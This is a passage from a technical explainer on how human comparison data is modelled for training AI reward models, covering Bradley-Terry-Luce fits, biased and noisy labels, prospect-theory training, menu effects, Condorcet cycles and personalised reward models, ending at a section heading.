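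To see why this can work, suppose three annotators choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If the two scores start equal, each label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the label's β. The correct answer gets the higher score if its label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. If all four labels have the same β, the biased answer gets the higher score, whatever that β is.

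Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and in most of their datasets the researchers marked the biased answer as preferred more often than the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows the percentage of the language model's answers that were correct after this training. Before it, the figure was 42.4 percent.

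| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

When there were three biased labels for every correct one, other fixed values of β performed as badly as β = 1, as expected from the argument about the four annotators.

The labels were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on real annotators' mistakes. The improvement depended heavily on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four kinds it identified less than 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. Much of the correction therefore seems to come from the judge's opinion about which answer is biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting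 an AI model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

Using a low β also treats biased labels as noisy, but bias pushes choices in a particular direction. If every annotator is misled in the same way, there are no correct labels to weight more heavily. If 90 percent of annotators choose the biased answer and all labels have the same β, the fitted difference in value is 2.2/β in favour of that answer, so lowering β increases the difference.

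### Pairs that are hard to compare

Noise can also vary because some pairs are harder to compare than others. A simple model divides the difference in value by the comparison difficulty:

log odds of A over B = (value of A − value of B) / difficulty of the pair.

This can represent the weekend trips, where people choose Rome with a free breakfast over Rome without it 99 percent of the time, but over Lisbon only 52 percent of the time. If Rome and Lisbon are worth the same and the breakfast adds 1, a difficulty of 0.22 for the first comparison and 12.5 for the second gives these percentages.

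People in this model choose the better option in every pair more than half the time, so their choice probabilities never form a cycle. The probabilities also satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity if difficulty behaves like a distance, meaning that the difficulty of comparing A with C is at most the sum of the difficulties of comparing A with B and B with C. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. The value difference between A and C is the sum of the two smaller differences. The log odds of choosing A over C are this sum divided by the difficulty of comparing A with C, so they are at least as high as the lower of the log odds for A over B and B over C, as the condition requires.

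Xing derives a similar formula from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. In the theory's standard solution, the log odds are the difference in value divided by the cost of information, plus a term for how often the person picks each option overall. Xing's more general model keeps this form:

log odds = default + attention × value difference.

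Attention is zero or positive and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers anything that shifts the choice without depending on value, such as the order of the answers. The derivation covers only a special case, so Xing assumes the formula holds for comparisons in general.

The model distinguishes between people splitting almost evenly because two answers are close in value and because the difference is hard to notice. Two answers to a medical question may differ only in a few words, with a value difference of 0.1 and an attention of 1. In another pair, one answer may contain a dangerous dose deep in a long paragraph, with a value difference of 2 but an attention of 0.05. Without a default, the log odds of choosing the better answer are 0.1 for both pairs, so people choose it 52.5 percent of the time, and BTL gives both pairs the same small gap in score.

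Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better with at most a 5 percent chance of error. When the value difference is 2, this takes at least 2 labels if attention is 1 and more than 320 if attention is 0.05. The bound assumes that the analyst knows the size of the difference and the level of attention.

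Without defaults, the majority chooses the better option in every pair, but unequal attention can still make the cycle sum nonzero. Xing shows that a BTL fit can then put two options in the wrong order. He also found a small cyclic part in votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, although pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce this too.

### Gains, losses and Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation

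In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, the scale of value itself is distorted. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they have now. In the version that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to experiments in 1992, the value of a gain or loss of z dollars was typically

- z^0.88 for a gain,
- −2.25 × z^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent makes each further dollar matter slightly less, and the factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. Someone with these values would need a prize of about $251 to accept an even chance of losing $100. (This ignores another part of the theory, in which people overweight the probability of extreme outcomes.)

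If the reference point stays fixed, the theory gives every gamble one value, so preferences are transitive. BTL could fit such choices, but its scores would be these distorted values. If the reference point moves, the same option can change from a gain to a loss. For example, a salary of $50,000 is a gain to someone who expected $45,000 and a loss to someone who expected $55,000.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this theory to design a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation. It doesn't need comparisons, only a label for each output saying whether it is desirable. For each output, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the starting model. The reference point z₀ is the average r over the outputs that the model in training would produce. The value of the output is

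- λ_D × logistic(β(r − z₀)) if it is desirable,
- λ_U × logistic(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable.

Here β controls how quickly the value levels off, and the two λs set how much each kind of output counts. Training raises the average value. Making a desirable output more likely brings little benefit if it also raises the average r, because the reference point rises too.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation did as well as direct preference optimisation or better on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, a model trained on UltraFeedback solved 53.5 percent of a set of maths problems after Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, compared with 40.0 percent after direct preference optimisation.

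These results are weak evidence that annotators judge text as prospect theory predicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's original value curve with the logistic function, which was numerically more stable, and left out probability weighting. Both λs are 1 by default, so there is no loss aversion. When undesirable outputs counted twice as much as desirable ones, close to the human loss-aversion factor of 2.25, accuracy fell from 53.5 to 47.0 percent on maths and from 52.6 to 30.5 percent on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

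The flat ends of the value curve may also explain the good results. When r is far from the reference point, an example has almost no effect on training. This helps if the example has the wrong label, but the model may never learn from difficult examples that are correct.

*MR-Align* (2025) later used the method to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapted the method's loss functions to safe control tasks. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added the missing probability weighting in *Humanline*. On instruction following, training on fresh outputs from the model had given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. Their version closed this gap using the fixed data. But they did not test their assumption that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary outcomes.

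Labels from AI judges may contain different biases from labels by humans. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) cites a recent meta-analysis that estimated the human loss-aversion factor at about 1.96, where 1 means no loss aversion. In the paper's own experiments, estimates for nine language models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People who train robots or game-playing agents often compare two short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip and favour the one with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the behaviour in each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. They call this departure regret:

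regret = best total possible from the start − (rewards in the clip + best total possible from the end).

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step costs 1, so the best possible total is −5. In one clip, it takes two steps towards the goal. It has earned −2 and can get at best −3 from there, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip, it takes two steps away and is now seven steps from the goal, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each one half the time. In Knox and colleagues' model, the log odds are the difference in regret, so it predicts that people choose the clip with the steps towards the goal 98 percent of the time.

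Knox and colleagues tested the models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game. The average negative logarithm of the probability given to people's answers was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing, where lower is better. The regret model did best, but people's answers were still hard to predict. One reason may be that players often couldn't tell which route was best, although the regret model assumes they can.

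Judging by regret isn't irrational, and it can give a developer more information about the goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step would change a reward of −1 per step to +1, so the agent would do best to avoid the goal and keep walking. Comparing the total rewards of clips of the same length can't reveal this change, because both totals rise by the same amount, but comparing their regret can. Knox and colleagues also found that agents trained with the regret model tended to perform better.

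In Knox and colleagues' model, a clip's regret doesn't depend on which clip it is compared with. Choices therefore follow the BTL model, with each clip's score equal to its negative regret, and no cycle is possible. Regret theory uses the word differently: regret there depends on the rejected option, which can produce cycles.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The standard counterexample to Luce's axiom is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Under the axiom, the odds between the car and the red bus stay at 1 to 1, so the commuter would choose each of the three options a third of the time, and driving would fall from 50 to 33 percent. More plausibly, the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, which changes the odds between the car and the red bus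 to 2 to 1.

Nothing about the commuter is irrational. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a particular morning, such as rain, makes the blue bus attractive too, so the random parts of their utilities move together. Nested logit represents this by putting similar options in a group. If all three options have a score of zero and the buses form a group, the probability of driving is

1 / (1 + 2^τ),

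where τ is between 0 and 1 and measures how independent the buses are. When τ is 1, the answer is Luce's one third. When τ is 0.5, it is 41 percent, and as τ approaches 0 it approaches one half.

Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, explains the same pattern with a procedure. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, rejects every option without it, and repeats this until one option is left. If "private" and "cheap" are equally important, and colour doesn't matter, the commuter picks "private" half the time and drives. The other half of the time, the commuter picks "cheap", rejects the car, and chooses either bus with equal probability.

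The procedure also accounts for the choices between weekend trips. Features that both options share can't eliminate either, so only the features that differ affect the choice. If Rome and Lisbon each have distinct features with a total weight of 1 and breakfast has a weight of 0.08, Rome with breakfast is chosen over Lisbon with probability 1.08/2.08, or about 52 percent. Rome with breakfast is always chosen over Rome without it.

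The attraction effect is harder to explain. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that people can choose an option more often when the menu includes a slightly worse version of it. For example, shoppers might split evenly between printer A, which is good and costs $300, and printer B, which is basic and costs $200. If the shop adds printer C, which is slightly worse than A and costs $320, hardly anyone buys C, but A's share rises.

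If utilities don't depend on the menu, no random utility model can predict that adding printer C to a choice between A and B will make people choose A more often. Whenever A has the highest utility of the three, it also has a higher utility than B, so people would have chosen A without C too. The same limit applies to nested logit and elimination by aspects.

Context-dependent utility models allow the effect by letting options change one another's scores. In a version that Arjun Seshadri, Alexander Peysakhovich and Johan Ugander studied in 2019, each option on a menu can raise or lower the score of every other. Suppose A and B have scores of 0, so people choose each half the time when those are the only options. If adding C, which has a score of −3, raises A's score by 0.5, people choose A 61 percent of the time, B 37 percent and C 2 percent. This flexibility requires many parameters, since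 100 options have 9,900 possible effects on one another.

Pairwise data alone can't show whether adding a third option would change the odds between two others, though a nonzero cycle sum may be an indirect sign. With these printer scores, the log odds are 0 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 3.5 for A over C, so the cycle sum is −0.5. But a model without menu effects also fits these numbers if people find C easier to compare with A than with B. The two explanations differ only in what happens when all three printers are on the menu.

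Context dependence matters for feedback on AI outputs when annotators rank several outputs shown together. If developers split the ranking into pairs, each preference may still depend on the other outputs shown, but the pairs no longer record which outputs those were.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these models imply that people want one thing and choose another. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that behaviour alone can't support that conclusion. They model a person as a reward function, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

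Consider someone who always takes cake when she could have fruit. At least four accounts fit her behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake | She takes what she wants more |
| Fruit | She takes what she wants less |
| Neither more than the other | She takes cake whatever she wants |
| Fruit, for her health | She gives in when she sees cake |

The first three are simple cases of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate explanations, and similar ones exist for any behaviour. We can say that people want exactly what they do and are perfectly rational, that they want the opposite and are perfectly irrational, or that they want nothing in particular and act by a fixed rule. Even complete knowledge of her behaviour wouldn't rule out any of these accounts, because each can be extended to match whatever she does.

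Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations are among the simplest, so we can't reject them for being complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The strange explanations add only a few lines to such a description. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, for example why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

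Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that realistic explanations are more complex. Their firmer result is that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Similarly, in Boltzmann rationality, reversing the signs of all the values and of β leaves every choice probability unchanged. Analysts rule this out by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what is better for them.

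Xing proves a similar result for comparisons. If people choose A over B 73 percent of the time, the log odds are about 1, and many combinations produce this number.

| Value of A minus value of B | Attention | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We can pick any values and any levels of attention, and then choose a default for each pair that gives the observed log odds. More labels only make our estimate of the log odds more precise. If we assume there are no defaults, the choices show which option in each pair is better, but not by how much, because a larger difference in value with less attention gives the same log odds.

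Both results allow a lot of freedom, which analysts can restrict with assumptions that don't come from the data. For example, assuming that attention is the same for every pair and that there are no defaults gives BTL again. A wrong assumption, however, can make analysts confident in a wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what people want or how rational they are "normative" and point out that we rely on them constantly. People often agree about when someone else is making a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions.

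Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls his bet, perhaps because she wants his money and her cards are strong, or because she wants him to win and his confidence suggests that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from her cards or from Bob's behaviour, but for a human Alice, we would first need to know which patterns in her brain represent the cards.

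Researchers can measure attention and defaults directly by using questions with known answers. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The default in favour of length is the log odds of that choice, 0.41. If they choose the longer answer 82 percent of the time when it is better by 1, the log odds are 1.52, and subtracting the default gives an attention of about 1.11. If they then choose the longer answer in a new pair 70 percent of the time, the log odds are 0.85, and we can infer that it is better by (0.85 − 0.41)/1.11, or about 0.4. This inference works only if attention and the default are the same in the new pair, and they may differ when annotators overlook a serious error. Someone also has to decide what the known answers are.

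Response times add information that choices lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about this. The most sensitive person's choices were six times as sensitive to the same difference as the least sensitive person's.

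These were judgments of angles, and speed may be harder to interpret when people choose between AI outputs. An annotator who misses a hidden error may choose quickly because one answer reads better, and the speed would look like evidence of a large difference in value.

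## How do rational people who disagree break the model?

BTL can fail to describe a group's choices even when it describes each person's exactly, because people can have different strengths for the same options. Suppose half the users of a chatbot have strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for answers A, B and C, and the other half have strengths of 1, 9 and 1. If a developer pools their choices, the probability of choosing one answer over another is the average of the two groups' probabilities.

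| Pair | First group | Second group | Pooled | Pooled log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.425 | −0.30 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.825 | 1.55 |
| C over A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.300 | −0.85 |

The cycle sum is zero within each group but about 0.40 for the pooled choices, so no single set of BTL scores can reproduce them. From the first two rows, BTL would predict that users choose A over C 78 percent of the time, but they do so only 70 percent. The majority preferences don't form a cycle, since most users choose B over A, A over C and B over C.

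The mismatch arises because pooling averages probabilities, while BTL requires the log odds around the cycle to add up to zero. The two groups' log odds for A over B are 1.10 and −2.20, which average −0.55. The averages for B over C and C over A are 1.65 and −1.10, so the three averages add up to zero. But because the logistic curve is not a straight line, pooling moves each average towards zero by a different amount, and the pooled log odds add up to 0.40.

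The pooled choices also don't reveal the users' average score. The average log odds for A over B in these two groups is −0.55, but the pooled figure would also be 42.5 percent if everyone had log odds of −0.30. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a developer can't learn a mixed population's average score from anonymous choices. The developer would also need further assumptions about the groups, or a record of who made each choice.

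### Condorcet's paradox

Disagreement can also produce a cycle. In an example named after the Marquis de Condorcet, a third of the population ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the population then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The cycle sum is 2.08, although no individual's preferences are cyclic.

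These probabilities are the same as the diner's with three moods, except that here each ranking belongs to a different person. They are also the largest equal majorities that the triangle condition allows.

The cycle can persist even when people make errors in choosing. If each group follows BTL with strengths of 100, 10 and 1 for its first, second and third choices, each option in the cycle still beats the next with a pooled probability of 61 percent.

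Many kinds of disagreement can't produce a majority cycle. In a cycle of three options, each option must be somebody's last choice. Suppose three answers differ only in length, and each user prefers answers closer to their ideal length. Then nobody ranks the medium-length answer last, so the majority preferences form a ranking, however much users disagree about the ideal length. The economist Duncan Black made this argument in 1948.

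### How likely is a majority cycle?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of AI responses grows. They concluded that no reward model can represent such preferences, where representing them only requires giving the higher score to whichever of two responses the majority prefers. Without ties, such scores exist exactly when there is no majority cycle.

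This condition is much weaker than BTL, which has to match the size of each majority as well as its direction. For the two groups of chatbot users, scores of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C agree with every majority, although no BTL scores give the right probabilities. A population can therefore violate BTL and still have a reward model in Liu and colleagues' sense.

For three responses, Liu and colleagues simulated populations with different shares of the six possible rankings, and about 6 percent of these populations had a majority cycle. With n responses and at least three labellers, they proved that the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least

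1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

A simple case shows why the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Suppose three labellers each pick one of the six rankings of three responses at random. Of the 216 possible combinations, 12 produce a cycle, which is 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of a cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44 percent. With 300 responses, it is over 99 percent.

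The theorem assumes that each labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses, drawn independently of the other labellers' rankings. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. In the other, rankings follow Luce's model, in which a labeller repeatedly picks a favourite from the responses that remain. This version requires the responses' strengths to stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

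The second version seems more realistic, but all its labellers share the same strengths. The probability that a labeller ranks one response above another is then exactly the BTL probability, so the cycles come from having few labellers. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, three labellers produce a majority cycle about 2.5 percent of the time, while a thousand would almost never produce one. The theorem therefore applies to a panel of fixed size that judges more and more responses, and it doesn't show that majorities in a large population form cycles.

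Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers usually rank only a few responses. Real populations also don't hold every ranking equally often. In the pooled ratings of 100 jokes, fewer than 0.1 percent of triples were cyclic. Disagreement can also change the sizes of majorities without creating a cycle, as in the chatbot example, and this doesn't require the special pattern of rankings that a cycle does.

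### Groups that nobody has labelled

A developer who suspects that there are two types of user, but doesn't know who belongs to which, can fit a mixture model:

P(A over B) = p × a₁/(a₁ + b₁) + (1 − p) × a₂/(a₂ + b₂).

Here p is the first type's share of the choices, a₁ and b₁ are that type's strengths for A and B, and a₂ and b₂ are the second type's.

Anonymous pairwise choices can be enough to fit this model, but only with five or more options. Four options give six pooled probabilities, which are too few to determine the seven unknowns (three relative strengths for each type, plus p). With five options, there are ten probabilities and nine unknowns.

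Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that the equations nearly always have a unique solution, which isn't guaranteed just because they outnumber the unknowns. For two types and at least five options, the exact pooled probabilities determine both sets of strengths and p, apart from which type comes first. Four options are enough if people choose a favourite from each set of three or rank all the options.

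The mixture can't always be recovered. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite scores. If one group chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, the other does so 10 percent of the time. Every pooled probability is then one half, and one group of indifferent people would produce the same data. Fang and colleagues credit Zhao and Xia with proving in 2019, by constructing an example, that recovery can fail.

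Such exact coincidences are rare, but the theorem assumes that the analyst knows the pooled probabilities exactly. In practice, the analyst would need a great many choices to separate groups that are nearly opposite. The theorem also requires comparisons between all pairs of at least five options, so it doesn't cover a dataset with only two outputs for each prompt.

Rankings of three or more outputs help separate hidden groups because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same person. If two groups with opposite preferences rank three answers without error, the data contain only A, B, C and C, B, A. Indifferent people would produce all six possible rankings equally often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Chidambaram and colleagues' argument that choices between two outputs can be insufficient to separate hidden groups, and that developers should collect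 richer feedback, such as comparisons of three outputs. Their training method estimates the hidden types while training an AI model for each.

### A score function for each user or type

Disagreement is easier to model if the dataset records who made each choice. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) sorts users into clusters and gives each cluster its own BTL scores. With enough choices from each user, a developer could fit a separate reward model for every one of them.

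Few datasets have many comparisons from each person. PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries judged chatbot outputs. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) could use 1,287 of its participants, who had about six conversations each. In a dataset of Reddit summaries, only 40 people had made at least 50 comparisons, although those 40 had made about 3,750 each.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu et al., 2024) addresses this by sharing most of the model between users. A network converts each output into a short list of features, which are the same for everyone, and each user has their own list of weights. The user's score for an output is the weighted sum of its features. Everyone's choices help train the features, so a user's own choices only have to determine a few weights. If there are too few choices even for that,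 users in the same cluster can share weights. This reduces random error but misrepresents people who differ from the rest of their cluster.

A model can also predict a user's weights from facts such as age and education, without using any of that user's earlier choices. In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) start with a separate parameter for every combination of a user feature and an output feature. With 20 user features and 4,096 output features, there are 81,920 parameters. They then assume that a few hidden factors explain how the two kinds of feature combine. With three factors, there are at most (20 + 4,096) × 3 = 12,348 parameters. Their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so this reduction shrinks the bound by a factor of about 2.6.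 But two users with the same recorded features get the same scores, even if they want different things.

A written profile of the user is another source of information, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that whether it helps depends on the underlying model. A history of the user's activity is not always enough either. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could compare its method with six personalised reward models on only one family of tasks, because users in the other families had a history but no recorded preferences.

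Good results on simulated users can be misleading. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) tested reward models that combine several scorers, with weights that can vary by user. With 50 examples from each of five simulated users, the paper's own version became more accurate, but two similar models became less accurate. There was little room for improvement because a single reward model already averaged 92.4 percent accuracy, probably because each test compared the outputs that the simulated user liked most and least.

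### Does the personal part improve predictions?

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by splitting each user's weights into two parts:

user's weights = shared weights + personal deviation.

Setting every deviation to zero gives one reward model for everyone. The difference in accuracy between this shared model and the full model shows how much the personal part contributes.

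They used choices by 200 people from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. They started from an existing reward model that predicted 64.0 percent of new choices, and their model predicted 3 percentage points more. But removing the personal part changed accuracy by only 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the improvement came from the shared part. When they fitted deviations from the shared weights for 60 new users, accuracy was 1.24 points lower with five choices per user than with the shared weights alone. It was no better with 50 choices.

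A test that finds no effect may just be insensitive, so Eldagla and colleagues also tried their method on 60 simulated users with known differences in taste. Weights fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about 40 points better than weights fitted to another user. In the real data from Community Alignment and PRISM, this advantage was about zero. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half the users for it and half against, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent.

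The method can therefore detect strong differences that it can represent. The real users may still differ more weakly, or in ways the features don't capture. Eldagla and colleagues took all their features from one reward model, and even in the simulation their method matched only about half the users to the right set of weights.

Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the published code of LoRe, an earlier method with a short list of weights per user. The code formatted chosen outputs as plain text but kept brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so the model could predict which output had won from the punctuation. After they corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 percent.

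Methods that adapt to a new user from a few choices must also account for uncertainty about that user's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) therefore estimates a range of plausible weights for each new user before calculating a score.

### A range of scores for each output

Developers who have only anonymous comparisons can still look for outputs that divide people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other information to details of the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. A standard reward model learns to give these details low scores, although they matter a great deal to the students who need them.

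The users' incomes are an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that a standard BTL fit to such data ranks options by Borda count. Their alternative, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each output.

Anonymous choices can reveal this range. Suppose answer X has a score of 2 for half the users and −2 for the other half, while answer Y has a score of 0 for everyone. Both have an average score of 0, and users choose X over Y half the time. The table shows how often X and Y each win against two other answers, each with the same score for every user.

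| Opponent | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a score of 1 | 39 percent | 27 percent |
| Answer with a score of −1 | 61 percent | 73 percent |

X's results are closer to even against both opponents. A model that allows a range of scores can fit this with a wide range for X and a narrow one for Y, while BTL gives both the same score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful output and others the less harmful one. Their model detected the conflict without data on which instructions each annotator had received. Penalizing outputs with a wide range of scores made the model much less likely to favor answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around an AI model's safety training.

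But a wide range doesn't prove that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count errors of judgment as hidden context, and an answer that everyone finds hard to assess could produce the same flat results as X.

### Adapting to a new user without retraining

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to infer a new user's preferences from some of their past choices. The network then predicts the user's next choice without any change to its parameters. This method requires several choices that the developer knows come from the same user or type of user.

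They trained two networks on simulated users, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar types of user. One was a simplified single-layer transformer, and the other was GPT-2, a small language model. The table shows the percentage of choices each predicted correctly.

| Network | Information about each past choice | Familiar types | New types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | Choice only | 93.6 | 78.3 |
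| GPT-2 | Choice only | 92.5 | 69.4 |
| Single layer | Choice and response time | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-2 | Choice and response time | 90.5 | 87.5 |

Response times helped with new types because people decide faster when the difference in score is large. In the simulations, where each choice is coded as +1 or −1, a user's average choice divided by their average response time is proportional to this difference. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy for new participants from 63.1 to 70.5 percent when it had 16 past choices.

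Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't support correct adaptation to new users, but their proof covers only the single-layer network. That network has to convert average choices into scores with a straight-line formula, but the actual relationship is a curve. An ordinary BTL fit would recover the new user's weights from enough choices on sufficiently varied pairs, so the limitation is in the network rather than the choices. The results for GPT-2 suggest that larger networks can have a similar problem, but don't show that they must.

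### Disagreement and shared mistakes

A model of disagreement still assumes that each person follows BTL, or at least has transitive preferences, but changes whose scores it learns. A model of cyclic or biased choice changes the description of how a single person chooses. Separating the two groups of chatbot users reduces the cycle sum from 0.40 to zero, because each group follows BTL. The phone shopper's cycle remains even when her choices are separated from everyone else's, because it comes from the way she compares phones.

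Personalisation can therefore serve people who disagree, but it doesn't correct an error they share. Suppose Ana values a short answer at 1 and a long one at 0, while Ben's values are the reverse. When they choose, both overrate the long answer by 1 because its length impresses them.

| User | True values: short, long | Scores fitted to the user's choices: short, long |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
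| Ben | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

A personalised reward model correctly learns that Ben likes long answers more than Ana does. But it gives Ana's two answers the same score, although the short one is better for her. If a developer split the scores as Eldagla and colleagues do, the error would be in the shared part. The developer couldn't fix this by deleting that part, because doing so would also remove what people rightly agree on, such as a preference for accurate answers.

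Personalising reward models can make individual errors worse. If some annotators are too impressed by a confident tone and others are too suspicious of it, their errors partly cancel when a developer pools their choices. A separate reward model for each person would learn that person's error in full.

Treating disagreement as error also causes a problem. In the college example, the students who want to hear about the Pell Grant are a minority, so a developer who gives less weight to unusual choices would make the chatbot even less useful to them.

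## Can comparison data separate irrationality from disagreement?

It matters whether conflicting choices reflect disagreement or mistakes, because a developer can give people who disagree separate reward models, but mistakes need correcting. Suppose 60 percent of recorded choices favour answer A over answer B. The pooled record would be the same whether every user chose A 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the answers are close in value or hard to compare, or 60 percent of users always chose A and the rest always chose B.

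Comparisons among three or more options give a developer more evidence for distinguishing the explanations, because each explanation restricts which pooled probabilities can occur together. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) derives these restrictions for disagreement and for comparison difficulty, and applies them to two experiments.

### Averages of consistent people

Si starts from a person who gives each option one utility on a single scale. The person becomes more likely to choose an option as its utility rises and less likely as its rival's utility rises. BTL is a special case. Pooled choices are collectively rationalizable if they are an average of the choices of such people, weighted by each type's share of the population. There can be any number of types of people, and their scales can differ.

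Si uses geometry because nobody could check every possible population. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and A over C are the coordinates of a point in a cube. The point for a person with a single scale must lie in one of six regions, one for each ranking of the three options, and these regions together fill a quarter of the cube. The pooled choices of a population with two types lie on the straight line between the two types' points, closer to the larger type. All the possible averages form the convex hull of the six regions, which is the shape of a sheet stretched tightly around them. Disagreement alone can explain every pattern inside this shape and no others.

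For three options, the hull contains exactly the patterns that meet the triangle condition, which mixtures of rankings also have to meet. Letting each person make random errors doesn't loosen the condition. Someone with a single scale who ranks A above B above C chooses A over C at least as reliably as A over B or B over C, so P(C over A) is at most 1 minus the larger of those two probabilities. The triangle sum, P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A), is then at most 1 plus the smaller one, and so at most 2. It is at least 1 because the first two probabilities are each at least one half. The other rankings give the same limits, so the average across a group of people also lies between 1 and 2.

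Si finds that when there are at most six options, people who each have a fixed ranking and never make an error could produce any pooled choices that noisy people with single scales could. Pooled choices among so few options therefore can't show that anybody makes random errors.

The limits widen if some pairs are harder to compare than others. In the extreme case, someone who ranks A above B and B above C always chooses A over B and B over C, but finds A and C so hard to compare that they guess. Their triangle sum is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If everyone in a population has transitive preferences but can find any pair hard to compare, the limits are 0.5 and 2.5.

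### Three patterns

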